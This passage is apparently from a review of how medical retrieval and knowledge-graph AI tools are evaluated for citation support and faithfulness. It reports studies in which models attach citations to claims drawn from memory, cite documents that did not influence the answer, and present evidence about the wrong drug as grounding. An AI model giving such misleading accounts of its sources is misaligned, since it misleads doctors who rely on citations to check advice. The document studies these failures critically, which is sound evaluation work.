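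The system creates a link to a source when the descriptions of two entities have a cosine similarity above a threshold, which Wu and colleagues set at 0.5. The linked source therefore covers a similar topic but may not support the fact.

### The diabetes guideline system

Hu and colleagues' system is closer to the tools that doctors might use, because it answers questions from guidelines. It retrieves 15 triples from up to two hops away and adds five text passages. On 301 questions, the full system left out the required fact in 5.3% of answers and contradicted the evidence in 2.7%, compared with 16.3% for each error without retrieval. Two diabetes specialists, who did not know which system had written each answer, rated the full system 4.68 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.21 for the model alone.

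Adding the quality score to the ranking reduced omissions from 8.3% to 5.0%. Labelling the triples in the prompt by quality then reduced contradictions from 4.7% to 2.7%, though this second difference could be due to chance.

These results are promising but probably overstate the system's performance. Hu and colleagues wrote the questions from paths already in the graph, so every required fact was there to find. GLM-4-Plus, the model that answered the questions, had also helped extract the triples and graded the answers for omissions and contradictions, so the specialists' ratings are better evidence.

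Even though the graph contained every fact needed, 16 answers left out the required one. In 15 of these cases, the search had not ranked that fact among the top 15 triples, often because the question did not name the entity where the path began or because entities with very many connections crowded out the right one. Doctors' questions won't come from the graph's own paths, so facts missing from the graph would add to these failures.

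### When a graph helps

In *A Pilot Empirical Study on When and How to Use Knowledge Graphs*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt six graph methods, including KG-RAG, and tested them with small open models. On Chinese medical exams, KG-RAG raised the accuracy of Qwen1.5-7B from 64% to 75% for medical practitioner questions and from 64% to 77% for pharmacist questions.

The large gains seen on exams did not appear in medical consultations. On a set of Chinese consultations with several turns, the model without a graph had an F1 score of 69.0, and the six graph methods scored between 65.5 and 68.5. F1 here measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer. On a set of English consultations, three methods improved on the model without a graph and three, including KG-RAG, did worse. These differences are small, and similarity to a reference answer is a crude measure of medical quality.

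One likely reason is that an exam question often depends on a single relation between two named things, which is what a graph stores, while a consultation contains details that can lead the search to irrelevant material, as they do in text retrieval. The quality of the graphs may also explain part of the difference, because Yuan and colleagues built one specially for the exams but used existing graphs for the consultations.

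Switching to a better model can also raise accuracy more than adding a graph. Qwen2-72B scored 85% on the practitioner questions without a graph, ten points more than the small model with KG-RAG. In Wu and colleagues' tests on MedQA, MedGraphRAG's advantage over text retrieval was 17.4 points with Llama 2 13B but 3.2 with GPT-4. All these models are old, and a current one would probably gain less from a graph on exam questions.

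### Missing, wrong and oversimplified facts

A triple holds only two entities and one relation, which is usually too little for a recommendation. For example, "Offer a DOAC to patients with atrial fibrillation, except those with a mechanical valve" can become "DOAC, recommended for, atrial fibrillation". Each part of the triple comes from the guideline, but the triple is false for patients with a mechanical valve. The same problem arises when a dose depends on kidney function or a drug is suitable only at one stage of a disease.

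Hu and colleagues found that 57 of the 859 wrong triples had lost a condition in this way, and another 28 had the relation reversed. These are small shares of the errors, but lost conditions may be especially dangerous because the triple looks reasonable and has a genuine source. Lost conditions also appeared among the errors that all three extraction models made, so agreement between models is not a reliable safeguard.

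Adding text can restore some of what the triples lose. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the question was which drugs patients with high uric acid should use cautiously. The graph supplied a warning about diuretics. A text passage added that the guideline advises caution for these patients but rules out diuretics for patients with gout, a distinction missing from the retrieved triples.

Dates and negations need similar care. If a committee changes a recommendation and the developers add the new triple without removing the old one, the search may return both. A note that a patient does not have pneumonia can also become a link between the patient and pneumonia. *ClinicalBench* (2026) describes a system for patient records that separates current from historical facts and keeps labels such as "Absent: pneumonia" when it turns the graph into text.

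A short path can also be clinically meaningless. Atrial fibrillation and valve disease are both heart diseases, so a graph may join them through the node "heart disease". This path is short and true but doesn't help anyone choose a drug. Zhou and colleagues deal with this problem in FAITH, a program that checks the claims in an answer against a graph. FAITH takes the shortest path between the two entities in a claim and measures how similar the relations along it are to the relation in the claim:

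S = (1/m) × Σ cos(rᵢ, r)

Here m is the number of edges in the path, rᵢ is the relation on each edge, and r is the relation in the claim. FAITH then lowers the score for longer paths and for paths that pass through very general nodes. Zhou and colleagues include the similarity measure because both "indication" and "contraindication" can link a drug directly to a disease, so path length alone cannot distinguish them.

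This approach's scores correlated fairly well (0.70) with clinicians' ratings of answers to 16 questions. But it would not catch the error in the valve example. If an answer recommends dabigatran for this patient's atrial fibrillation, the program may reduce the advice to "dabigatran, treats, atrial fibrillation". The graph contains a direct edge matching that claim, so the claim should score well.

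FAITH performed worse when Zhou and colleagues deleted 20% of the nodes in UMLS at random or added 20% more edges, all of them false. Real errors may do more harm than this test suggests, because they are not random. For example, a model that drops exceptions when it extracts triples is likely to do so throughout a guideline. FAITH also excludes claims whose entities it cannot find in the graph, so the score may not cover an answer's most unusual advice.

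### Whether the path explains the answer

Developers often present a path from the graph as an explanation of the answer. The path shows only what the search retrieved, so the model may have reached its answer another way and fitted the path to it afterwards (post-rationalisation), just as it can with a cited passage. The path is still useful because a doctor who sees "warfarin, indicated for, mechanical heart valve" can check the fact and follow it to its source.

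Doubts about whether graph paths explain a model's answers are older than today's language models. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, studied small models that used a graph to answer common-sense questions or recommend products. These models gave weights to parts of the graph, and researchers had treated the weights as explanations. Raman and colleagues could change the graphs extensively, for instance by swapping relations or reconnecting edges to the wrong entities, with little or no loss of performance. If a model does equally well with a nonsensical graph, a sensible path from the original graph is a poor explanation of its success. Current language models typically receive graph content as text in a prompt, so the result is a reason to test them but doesn't show how they behave.

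*Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether answers came from the retrieved facts, and it judged that they did in at least 90% of cases. This is a weak test because the judge, like a doctor reading a citation, can assess only whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to how the answer was produced.

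The displayed evidence can also omit information that determined the result. In *OntoKG-EQ*, Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) audited a system that answers financial questions by running fixed queries on a graph. In two of 21 findings, the evidence shown to the user lacked trading-volume figures that the result depended on. A medical tool could similarly rule out dabigatran because of the valve but display only the path from warfarin to atrial fibrillation.

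### Deleting parts of the path

A better test is to change the graph and see whether the answer changes. In the valve example, a researcher could delete the edge that marks dabigatran as contraindicated. If the model switches from warfarin to dabigatran, the edge influenced its answer. If it still answers warfarin, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be relying on what it learned in training or on the edge that lists warfarin as recommended for mechanical valves.

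*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to medical exam questions. A language model extracted a graph of 53,411 nodes and 133,287 edges from StatPearls, a collection of medical articles. For each question, the system finds the shortest path between the entities mentioned, turns the path into a short paragraph and gives it to the model as context. It then deletes one node, one edge or one sub-path (usually a whole triple) at a time and records whether the model chooses a different option.

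Their main example concerns a baby born without kidneys. This caused a shortage of amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios), which in turn left the lungs underdeveloped (pulmonary hypoplasia). The question asks whether to classify the condition as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The right answer is a sequence, because one defect sets off a chain of others. The system retrieved this path:

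pulmonary hypoplasia — is risk factor for → persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn — has risk factor → oligohydramnios

With the full path, the model wrongly answered "an association". It gave the correct answer, "a sequence", when the system deleted the middle node and also when it deleted only the second relation. But when the system deleted the whole second triple, which includes that relation, the model went back to "an association".

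The system tells the user that persistent pulmonary hypertension is the most important condition for answering the question. However, the path contains no information about how to classify the baby's condition, and removing the node corrected the mistake. The deletion test found a node that affected the answer, but the explanation does not show that the effect was harmful, so a doctor would naturally assume that the condition supports the answer.

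It is also unclear why the answer changed. Deleting a node leaves broken phrases such as "pulmonary hypoplasia is risk factor for", and the odd wording, rather than the missing fact, may have changed the answer. The model also returned to the wrong answer after a larger deletion, which makes the node's importance a less convincing explanation on its own. Running the question with no path, and repeating it with the path unchanged, would help separate these possibilities.

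Balanos and colleagues summarise the effects of the three types of deletion on two sets of exam questions:

| Exam set | Node | Edge | Sub-path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 41 (32%) | 30 (23%) | 57 (45%) | 128 |
| MMLU | 6 (16%) | 8 (22%) | 23 (62%) | 37 |

On MedMCQA, sub-path deletions account for 45% of the answer changes. The percentages in the table, which were added for this report, are shares of the changes and not rates of change, because the three counts in each row sum to the total. Calculating a rate would also require the number of deletions of each type that left the answer unchanged. The table suggests that sub-paths matter most, as one would expect since deleting them removes more text, but it does not show how often the model depended on the graph.

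The other findings also warrant caution. Changes to the answer most often came from deletions near the start of the path. Disease, symptom and body-part nodes had the most influence, but diseases and symptoms are also the two most common node types in the graph. The method's clearest advantage is that it needed fewer calls to the language model, about 20 per question compared with more than 60 for a method that deletes a few words of text at a time.

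Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, criticise KGRAG-Ex for not evaluating the quality of its explanations. Their own method, which they tested on stories and trivia, also deletes nodes and edges but measures how far the meaning of the answer shifts:

importance = 1 − similarity(original answer, new answer)

It then divides each score by the highest score for that question. This makes the scores easy to compare but hides how large the effects were. If a model answers from memory and the deletions alter only its wording, the node whose deletion changed the wording most still gets a score of 1.

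Li and colleagues checked XGRAG's explanations by assuming that the parts of the graph most similar to the answer were the ones that mattered. By this standard, XGRAG did about 15% better than a method that deletes text. But a fact's similarity to the answer doesn't show that the model used it.

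## Whether the cited source supports the claim

To measure citation support, researchers split an answer into claims, pair each claim with its cited source, and judge whether the source entails the claim. Their choices at each step strongly affect the result, and published figures for the share of supported claims range from 13% to over 99%.

### Splitting, pairing and judging

Splitting an answer into separate statements matters because a source may support only half of a sentence. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the developers of MedGraphRAG, used GPT-4 to do the splitting in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, the first version of the SourceCheckup study. For example, GPT-4 split a sentence about how often a gene variant leads to iron overload disease in men and in women into a statement for each sex. A doctor checked 330 statements from 72 answers.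 All of them were in the original answers, and GPT-4 had missed only six others.

But splitting can also remove the patient from a claim, as it can in FAITH, which checks claims against a graph. Once "prescribe apixaban for this patient" becomes "guidelines recommend a DOAC for people with atrial fibrillation and a raised risk of stroke", recommendation 1.6.3 fully supports the new claim and the test misses the error.

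Matching statements to sources is difficult because some tools put a citation after each statement, while others list their links at the end of a paragraph. Wu and colleagues therefore compared every statement in an answer with every source, so an answer with three statements and two sources gave six pairs. They counted a statement as supported if any of the sources supported it. This method favors the tool, since a doctor who clicks the link beside a claim may find a source that supports a different one.

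A physician, a classifier or a language model can judge whether a source supports a claim. Physicians are the most credible judges but can't read tens of thousands of claim-source pairs. The classifiers come from research on natural language inference (NLI) and take little compute to estimate the probability that a text entails a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Language models take more compute, but they can generate explanations for their verdicts and, with suitable instructions, detect partial support.

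### Citation precision and recall

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, use two measures that share their names with the search measures but apply to claims and citations:

citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations, read together / all claims

citation precision = citations that support at least part of their claim / all citations

Suppose a tool's answer names the right drug for a patient with atrial fibrillation and a mechanical valve, and contains four claims and five citations.

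| Claim | Cited source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin is the recommended anticoagulant for this patient | US sentence recommending warfarin for patients with mechanical valves | Full |
| This patient should not take a DOAC | European advice against DOACs for patients with mechanical valves | Full |
| (same claim) | Passage on how often to test patients who take warfarin | None |
| Warfarin needs regular blood tests and interacts with many foods | Passage on how often to test patients who take warfarin | Partial |
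| The usual target range for warfarin applies to this patient | US table of target ranges, with a footnote excluding mechanical valves | None |

Two of the four claims have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations support at least part of their claim, so citation precision is 60%. Wang and colleagues combine the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.55 here.

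If the developers had separated the table from its footnote when they split the guideline, a judge would probably accept the last claim. Recall would rise to 75% and precision to 80%, but the answer would be just as wrong. Both measures also give every claim the same weight, although the choice of drug matters far more than the remark about food.

A tool can score well without using its sources when it writes. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had models answer biomedical yes-or-no questions from memory, with explanations, and then searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for documents to attach to each statement. GPT-4o's answers had 80% recall and 81% precision, even though the documents could not have influenced them. When the models had to supply references from memory instead, the two smaller ones often gave wrong, invented or badly formatted ones. GPT-4o's references were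 well formatted, but all dated from before 2018.

### How reliable the judges are

Three doctors checked Wu and colleagues' automatic judge, GPT-4, on 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4's verdicts matched the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. That is good enough for comparing models, but any single figure could still be wrong. If GPT-4 misjudged 12% of supported statements and 12% of unsupported ones, a measured rate of 30% unsupported would mean a true rate of about 24%.

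People also find the task difficult. In *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with biomedical training compared 100 claims with article titles and abstracts. They rated each claim on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final rating for each. Their individual ratings had matched the final one for only 54, 57 and 69 claims, or for 73, 75 and 78 when the five categories were reduced to three.

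Jin and colleagues also trained two small language models, each with three billion parameters, to check claims against articles. Training raised their average accuracy on 14,274 claim-article pairs from about 51% to 73%, level with GPT-5 and other large models, so routine citation checking need not be expensive. The similar scores may partly reflect flaws in the test, including ambiguous claims and wrong labels. For example, one claim listed four treatments for post-traumatic stress, but its source discussed only two. The checker labeled this partial agreement, which counted as an error because the official label was neutral.

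Some language models used as judges are too strict and others too lenient. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) analysed the reasoning of six models that checked medical answers. Depending on the model, 3% to 21% of judgements did not account for some of the relevant evidence, and 6% to 22% drew conclusions that the evidence did not support, for instance by treating a passage as refuting a claim that it did not contradict.

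NLI classifiers can also miss unsupported claims. *Faithful by Design* (2026) evaluated AI summaries of clinical trials and found that NLI scores could not reliably detect claims that the source neither supported nor contradicted. These claims were the most common failure in the summaries, so the paper recommends using the scores only for screening.

### SourceCheckup

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of SourceCheckup, covered seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses, and sometimes contradicted them. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported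 statement.

A response counts as fully supported only if every statement in it is supported, so longer answers are more likely to fail. The answers the doctor checked in the 2024 version averaged 4.6 statements. If GPT-4o's answers were about that long and each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only about 19% of responses would be fully supported. The actual share was just over half, which suggests that unsupported statements cluster in particular answers. A doctor may therefore see several well-sourced answers in a row before a poorly sourced one.

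These results are for old models, and the problem of broken web addresses has largely gone. In the 2024 version, models without web access gave working addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. Most of the broken addresses seem to have been invented, because an internet archive had copies of at most 6.5% of those in each model's sample. Web search solved this problem for GPT-4, but the sources it cited still did not always support its claims.

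*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions that tend to be blurred in this history: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. Recommendation 1.6.3 exists and supports a general claim about atrial fibrillation, but it is inadequate for choosing a drug for the patient with the mechanical valve.

### Measurements from 2026

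Better models have not clearly improved results in every test. Jin and colleagues used their checker to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5 under seven instructions for citing sources. GPT-5 made more claims but hallucinated at a similar rate. The format of the instructions strongly affected the results, so part of the problem is how developers ask for citations.

*VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) reports some of the lowest rates of citation support. Four models answered 500 questions from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions, using three or five PubMed abstracts for each. An NLI classifier judged that only 27% to 41% of the citations supported their sentences. The share fell further when the models received up to 15 abstracts. When they received documents known to be relevant, their answers improved but citation support did not improve substantially. Ma and colleagues conclude that much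 of the problem comes from how models attach citations, not from the search. They call their measure "citation faithfulness", but it tests only whether the cited source supports the sentence.

GPT-4o reached about 80% in MedCite on the same kind of question, even though it is an older model. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. MedCite searched for documents to fit each finished statement, and its recall measure combined the documents before judging them. VERICITE's classifier checked each citation separately, so a sentence that combined findings from two abstracts could fail against both.

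Checking only abstracts can also understate support, because the evidence may be in the full paper. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) describes a checker that reads passages from the full text when the abstract isn't enough. On a small test set, it scored 4.5 points higher than strong methods limited to abstracts. This is only a partial defence of the models in VERICITE. They received just the abstracts, so even if the full paper supports a claim, the model did not get the claim from the text it cited.

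Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, set a stricter standard, closer to what a busy doctor needs. They told 14 models to follow every clinical claim with a short, word-for-word quotation from a guideline, so that a doctor could check the claim without opening the document. The 222 questions came from four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. One model did the retrieval for all 14, so differences in search could not affect the comparison.

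A program first checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section. A language model then received the question, the claim and its quotations, and judged whether the quotations supported every point in the claim. For claims with only partial support, it also searched the retrieved guideline sections for the missing evidence. The table shows the results for seven of the tested models as percentages of all their claims.

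| Model | With a word-for-word quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after searching the retrieved sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

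Claude Opus 5 quoted its sources accurately, but its quotations were too short to support everything it said. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. Its low score is partly due to its long sentences, which contain more claims to support. But it still scored below GPT-5.4 when Zhang and colleagues compared sentences of similar length.

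The last column suggests that the guideline did support most of these claims. A doctor who reads only the quotation can fully check 37% of Claude Opus 5's claims, while one who reads all the retrieved sections can check about 85%. The 85% figure is closer to what SourceCheckup measured, because its judge read whole web pages. By that standard, the better models of 2026 score above GPT-4o's 70%, although Zhang and colleagues made the task easier by ensuring that the guidelines contained the answers.

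Asking the models for quotations that supported every point of a claim improved most of their scores but did not close the gap. The main results seem fairly reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their labels agreed with the judge's at 0.86 and 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge agreed less well with one of two alternative language models (0.65), so small differences between models should not be given much weight.

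Most of the partly supported claims added a detail that was missing from the quotation. Zhang and colleagues also counted claims that made a recommendation stronger than the source did, or applied it to a wider population. Of the 401 claims by Claude Opus 5 that fell short, 40 exaggerated the strength and nine widened the population. These shares are small, but an overall support rate treats a missing start date the same as a missing exclusion, which is harder to notice and look up.

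### Evidence about the wrong drug

A claim can pass a support check even when its evidence is about a different drug than the doctor asked about. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, call this failure deceptive grounding. Suppose a doctor asks about edoxaban and the search returns a trial of apixaban. The tool writes, "In a large trial, treatment reduced strokes compared with warfarin," and cites the paper. The paper is real and supports the sentence, but the doctor will assume the sentence is about edoxaban.

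A careful judge should reject a claim that names edoxaban if the source names only apixaban. The error is harder to catch when the sentence does not name the drug, as here, or when splitting the answer removes the name. Caruzzo and colleagues report that such answers can score almost perfectly on automatic tests for hallucination, support and genuine citations.

Researchers tested 13 models on a benchmark that systematically varied the conditions. Under the most adversarial conditions, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87% across models. Extra training on medical text did not protect against it, and the rate reached 86.7% among the medical and biomedical models. When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the misattribution disappeared. The remaining failures were inventions, so removing the evidence did not lead the models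 to state that they had none.

The benchmark was designed to provoke the error, so its rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Caruzzo and colleagues also measured a deployed retrieval system, which gives a better estimate. Its error rate was 7.8% across 740 pairs of drugs and diseases. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, probably because a new drug has few papers of its own, so the search returns papers about older, similar drugs.

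The proposed remedy, an entity check, tests whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. It caught 98.7% of faulty answers, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged were faulty. If it did equally well on the deployed system, it would miss about one of the roughly 58 faulty answers and raise about two false alarms. If the error were rarer in another system, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags.

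This is a strong result for a fairly simple check, and developers have good reason to add it. But checking only the drug would not catch the error in the case of the patient with the mechanical valve, because Recommendation 1.6.3 is about DOACs but doesn't apply to that patient. Catching it requires a similar check on the population, which is harder because guidelines often leave an exclusion unstated or put it in another section.

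### Accurate statements that mislead

An answer can also mislead even when every statement in it is true and concerns the right drug. In *Position: Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) analysed a large set of queries on subjects such as disputed diagnoses and the safety of procedures. They argue that AI search systems take facts out of context, omit important sources and reinforce misconceptions that patients already hold.

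The wording of a question can cause all three problems. A patient who asks about the dangers of an operation may get a list of real complications, each with a good source, but no indication of how rare they are or of the risks of leaving the condition untreated. This answer would pass a check of whether each source supports its claim.

Doctors can be misled in the same way as patients, despite having more background knowledge. Suppose the doctor in the valve example asks only whether apixaban is safer than warfarin in atrial fibrillation. The tool could accurately reply, citing the US guideline, that patients on DOACs had fewer strokes and less bleeding inside the skull. Citation precision and recall would both be 100%, but neither measure can detect that the answer doesn't mention that people with mechanical valves are excluded.

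Finding omissions requires a separate list of what a good answer must include, such as the "must-have" statements that experts wrote for Kim and colleagues. Experts need a lot of time to write these lists, and the right list depends on the patient, since the valve exclusion is essential for this patient but a minor detail for most others.

Short quotations make a claim quicker to check, as Zhang and colleagues intend, but they omit the surrounding text, which may contain an exclusion. Wong and colleagues recommend that systems take more account of what a reader will infer from an answer and interpret source documents better. Both aims are sensible but hard to score, which may be why most tests check only whether the source supports the claim.

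### What evaluations leave out

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a scoping review from Beijing, found that only about a quarter of 157 studies of medical retrieval systems tested whether sources supported the answers. Twenty-two studies checked support for individual claims, sentences or citations. Twelve tested whether cited sources existed, were accurate and supported the text beside them. Nine tested how a system handled conflicting evidence, although guidelines from different countries and years often disagree.

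Many studies also gave readers little basis for trusting the judges. Of the 94 studies with human raters, only 26 reported how far the raters agreed. This is a serious gap because Jin and colleagues' trained annotators often differed from their own final verdict. Of the 41 studies that used a language model as a judge, only 15 reported any measure to control its biases.

Formal tests of safety, which could catch some of the omissions that tests of support miss, appeared in 45 studies.

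Evidence from real use is the scarcest. Of the 157 studies, two were prospective clinical studies and three monitored a system after deployment. SourceCheckup and the test by Zhang and colleagues evaluated general-purpose models, not the products sold to doctors. The 7.8% rate of deceptive grounding comes from a deployed system, but it covers only that system and one type of error. It is unsafe to assume that the commercial tools do as well as the best models in these tests, or as badly as the worst, until independent evaluators run the same checks on the tools' answers to doctors' own questions.

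## Whether the model used the source it cites

A cited passage can support an answer without having helped to produce it. Researchers test whether it helped by changing the text in the prompt, or the numbers inside the model, and seeing what happens to the answer and its citations. Their results suggest that models usually rely on retrieved text. However, models seem to attach citations by fairly crude matching of words and names, so a citation is weak evidence of where an answer came from.

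### What a faithful citation requires

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) defines a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. Later tests build on this definition. Ordinary checks of citation support do not test for a causal effect.

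Nobody can observe that effect directly, so Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that any faithful citation must meet:

- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either make a different statement or reach the same one by another route, such as another document or its memory.
- If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

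Suppose a tool recommends warfarin for the patient with the mechanical valve and cites the US guideline sentence. If we edit that sentence to recommend apixaban, the answer should change, unless the model has another basis for recommending warfarin. If we add a passage about flu vaccination, the tool should not cite it for the choice of anticoagulant.

A citation can meet both conditions and still be unfaithful, so these tests can identify unfaithful citations but cannot confirm that a citation is faithful. The results of altering the cited information are also hard to interpret, as with deletions from a knowledge graph. If the answer stays the same, the model may have switched to another basis for it or may never have used the cited sentence. Wallat and colleagues therefore tested only the condition about irrelevant documents.

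### Citations added after the answer

Some systems write the answer first and look for sources later, as in the PubMed experiment by Wang and colleagues. A document retrieved after the answer is written cannot have influenced it, so citations added this way cannot faithfully explain how the model produced the answer.

Other systems search first, write an answer without citations, and then run a separate search to find sources for it. The documents from the first search may have shaped the answer, but the citations come from the second. The second search may return a document the model relied on, but the method doesn't ensure it.

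Most of the tests below concern inline citations, which the model writes as part of its answer, with the documents in its prompt. These citations can be faithful, because the documents were available to influence the claim. But the model predicts a marker such as "[1]" the same way it predicts any other text, so it can cite a document that had no influence on the claim.

### Pasting a phrase into the wrong document

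Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained specifically to answer from retrieved documents. The questions came from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved documents and added inline citations.
2. The researchers took a phrase that carried a citation, usually about four tokens long, and pasted it onto the end of a different document.
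3. The model answered the question again with the altered document in its prompt.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document for the same phrase.

In one example, the researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. The model correctly answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two documents. The researchers then pasted his name onto a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. In its new answer, the model cited that text as well as the two original documents.

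They altered three kinds of document, and the results differed greatly:

| Document that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase appeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered document for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before, for another claim | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages leave out tests in which the phrase did not reappear, because those had no matching citation to compare.

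Wallat and colleagues tested whether the pasted phrase had turned the altered documents into real sources for the answer. They took the cases in which the model had cited an altered document and gave the model that document alone. It produced the phrase in only 14% to 21% of these cases, so most of the altered documents were not enough to answer the question. But when the model received only the documents it had originally cited, it produced the phrase less than half the time. Its output may be unstable, or some of the original citations may also have been unfaithful.

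### Why 57% overstates the problem

The paper's summary states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. In one of three planted conditions, the model cited 57% of the altered documents, which had the answer pasted onto the end. Ordinary documents don't have this addition, so the experiment does not show that more than half of the citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

The *Rocky* example also shows that the test can detect superfluous citations without establishing where the answer came from. The model kept both of its original citations, and they may well have been faithful. It could have taken the actor's name from one of those documents and then cited every document that contained the name. That would be careless and would mislead a reader who followed the extra link, but it would not be post-rationalisation, in which the answer comes from memory.

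Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it cited the altered passage much less often. It did so in 52 of 371 cases (14%) on NaturalQuestions, and in 15%, 9% and 3% of cases on three other question sets. These figures are for relevant passages that the model had not cited before, the condition in which the rate for Command-R+ was 57%.

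The two studies used different rules as well as different models. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original citation. In Wallat and colleagues' tests, Command-R+ could keep the original citation and add another. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every case, including those in which the phrase did not reappear. Counting all 702 of Wallat and colleagues' tests in this condition the same way lowers the rate from 57% to 39%.

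Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same prompts without the pasted phrase as a control. For relevant but uncited passages, the citation rate without the phrase is zero by construction, because the prompt is then identical to the original. For passages that the model had already cited for another claim, counting a citation anywhere in the answer is misleading. By that count, Qwen2.5-7B cited these passages in 100% of cases without the phrase and in 79% to 90% with it. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the matching claim, the rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues had also matched citations to the phrase, so their 55% does not have this flaw.

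Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that even the lower figures may have another explanation. Once the phrase is in the passage, a model that cites the passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the text provided. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result.

### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where the answer came from. They took a number that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a year, changed it throughout the passages and asked the question again. In one case, they changed the start date of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866. A model that answers "1866" must have used the passages. Qwen2.5-7B still answered "1037" and cited two of the edited passages.

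In six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory by this test. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as they did for their other claims, so readers could not use the presence of a citation to tell which claims came from memory.

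These rates are a better guide than 57% to how often a cited answer comes from memory, but they depend on the size of the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. It may be reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date. The test covers only claims that contain numbers. An earlier version roughly doubled the rates because it left the original date in some passage titles, where the model could still read it.

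A more basic limit is that the edit makes the passages disagree with the model's memory. In ordinary use the two usually agree, and then the model could be using either or both. Removing a source instead of changing it avoids this conflict, but it also has trouble showing which one the model used when they agree.

### Removing a source

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate how probable a given claim is under different prompts. The removal test compares the claim's probability with and without source j:

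Δⱼ = log p(claim | question, all sources) − log p(claim | question, all sources except j)

A large positive Δⱼ means that the claim becomes much less probable without the source. A negative value means that the source made a different claim more probable.

Suppose a tool retrieves three passages for the patient with the mechanical valve and answers "warfarin". The example below uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

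| Source removed | Probability of "warfarin" | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| US sentence recommending warfarin for patients with mechanical valves | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Passage on how often to test patients who take warfarin | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Recommendation 1.6.3, which favours a DOAC | 0.95 | −0.05 |

For the US sentence, Δ is log 0.90 − log 0.30, or 1.10, so the answer clearly depended on that sentence. The passage on blood tests made almost no difference, so if the tool cites it for the choice of drug, the citation is probably unfaithful.

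Now suppose the search also returns the European advice, which supports warfarin too. With all four passages, the probability of "warfarin" is 0.95. Removing either the US sentence or the European advice lowers it only to 0.94, because either passage is enough on its own. Δ is 0.01 in each case, so by this test neither passage appears to have mattered. But removing both lowers the probability to 0.30 and gives a Δ of 1.15.

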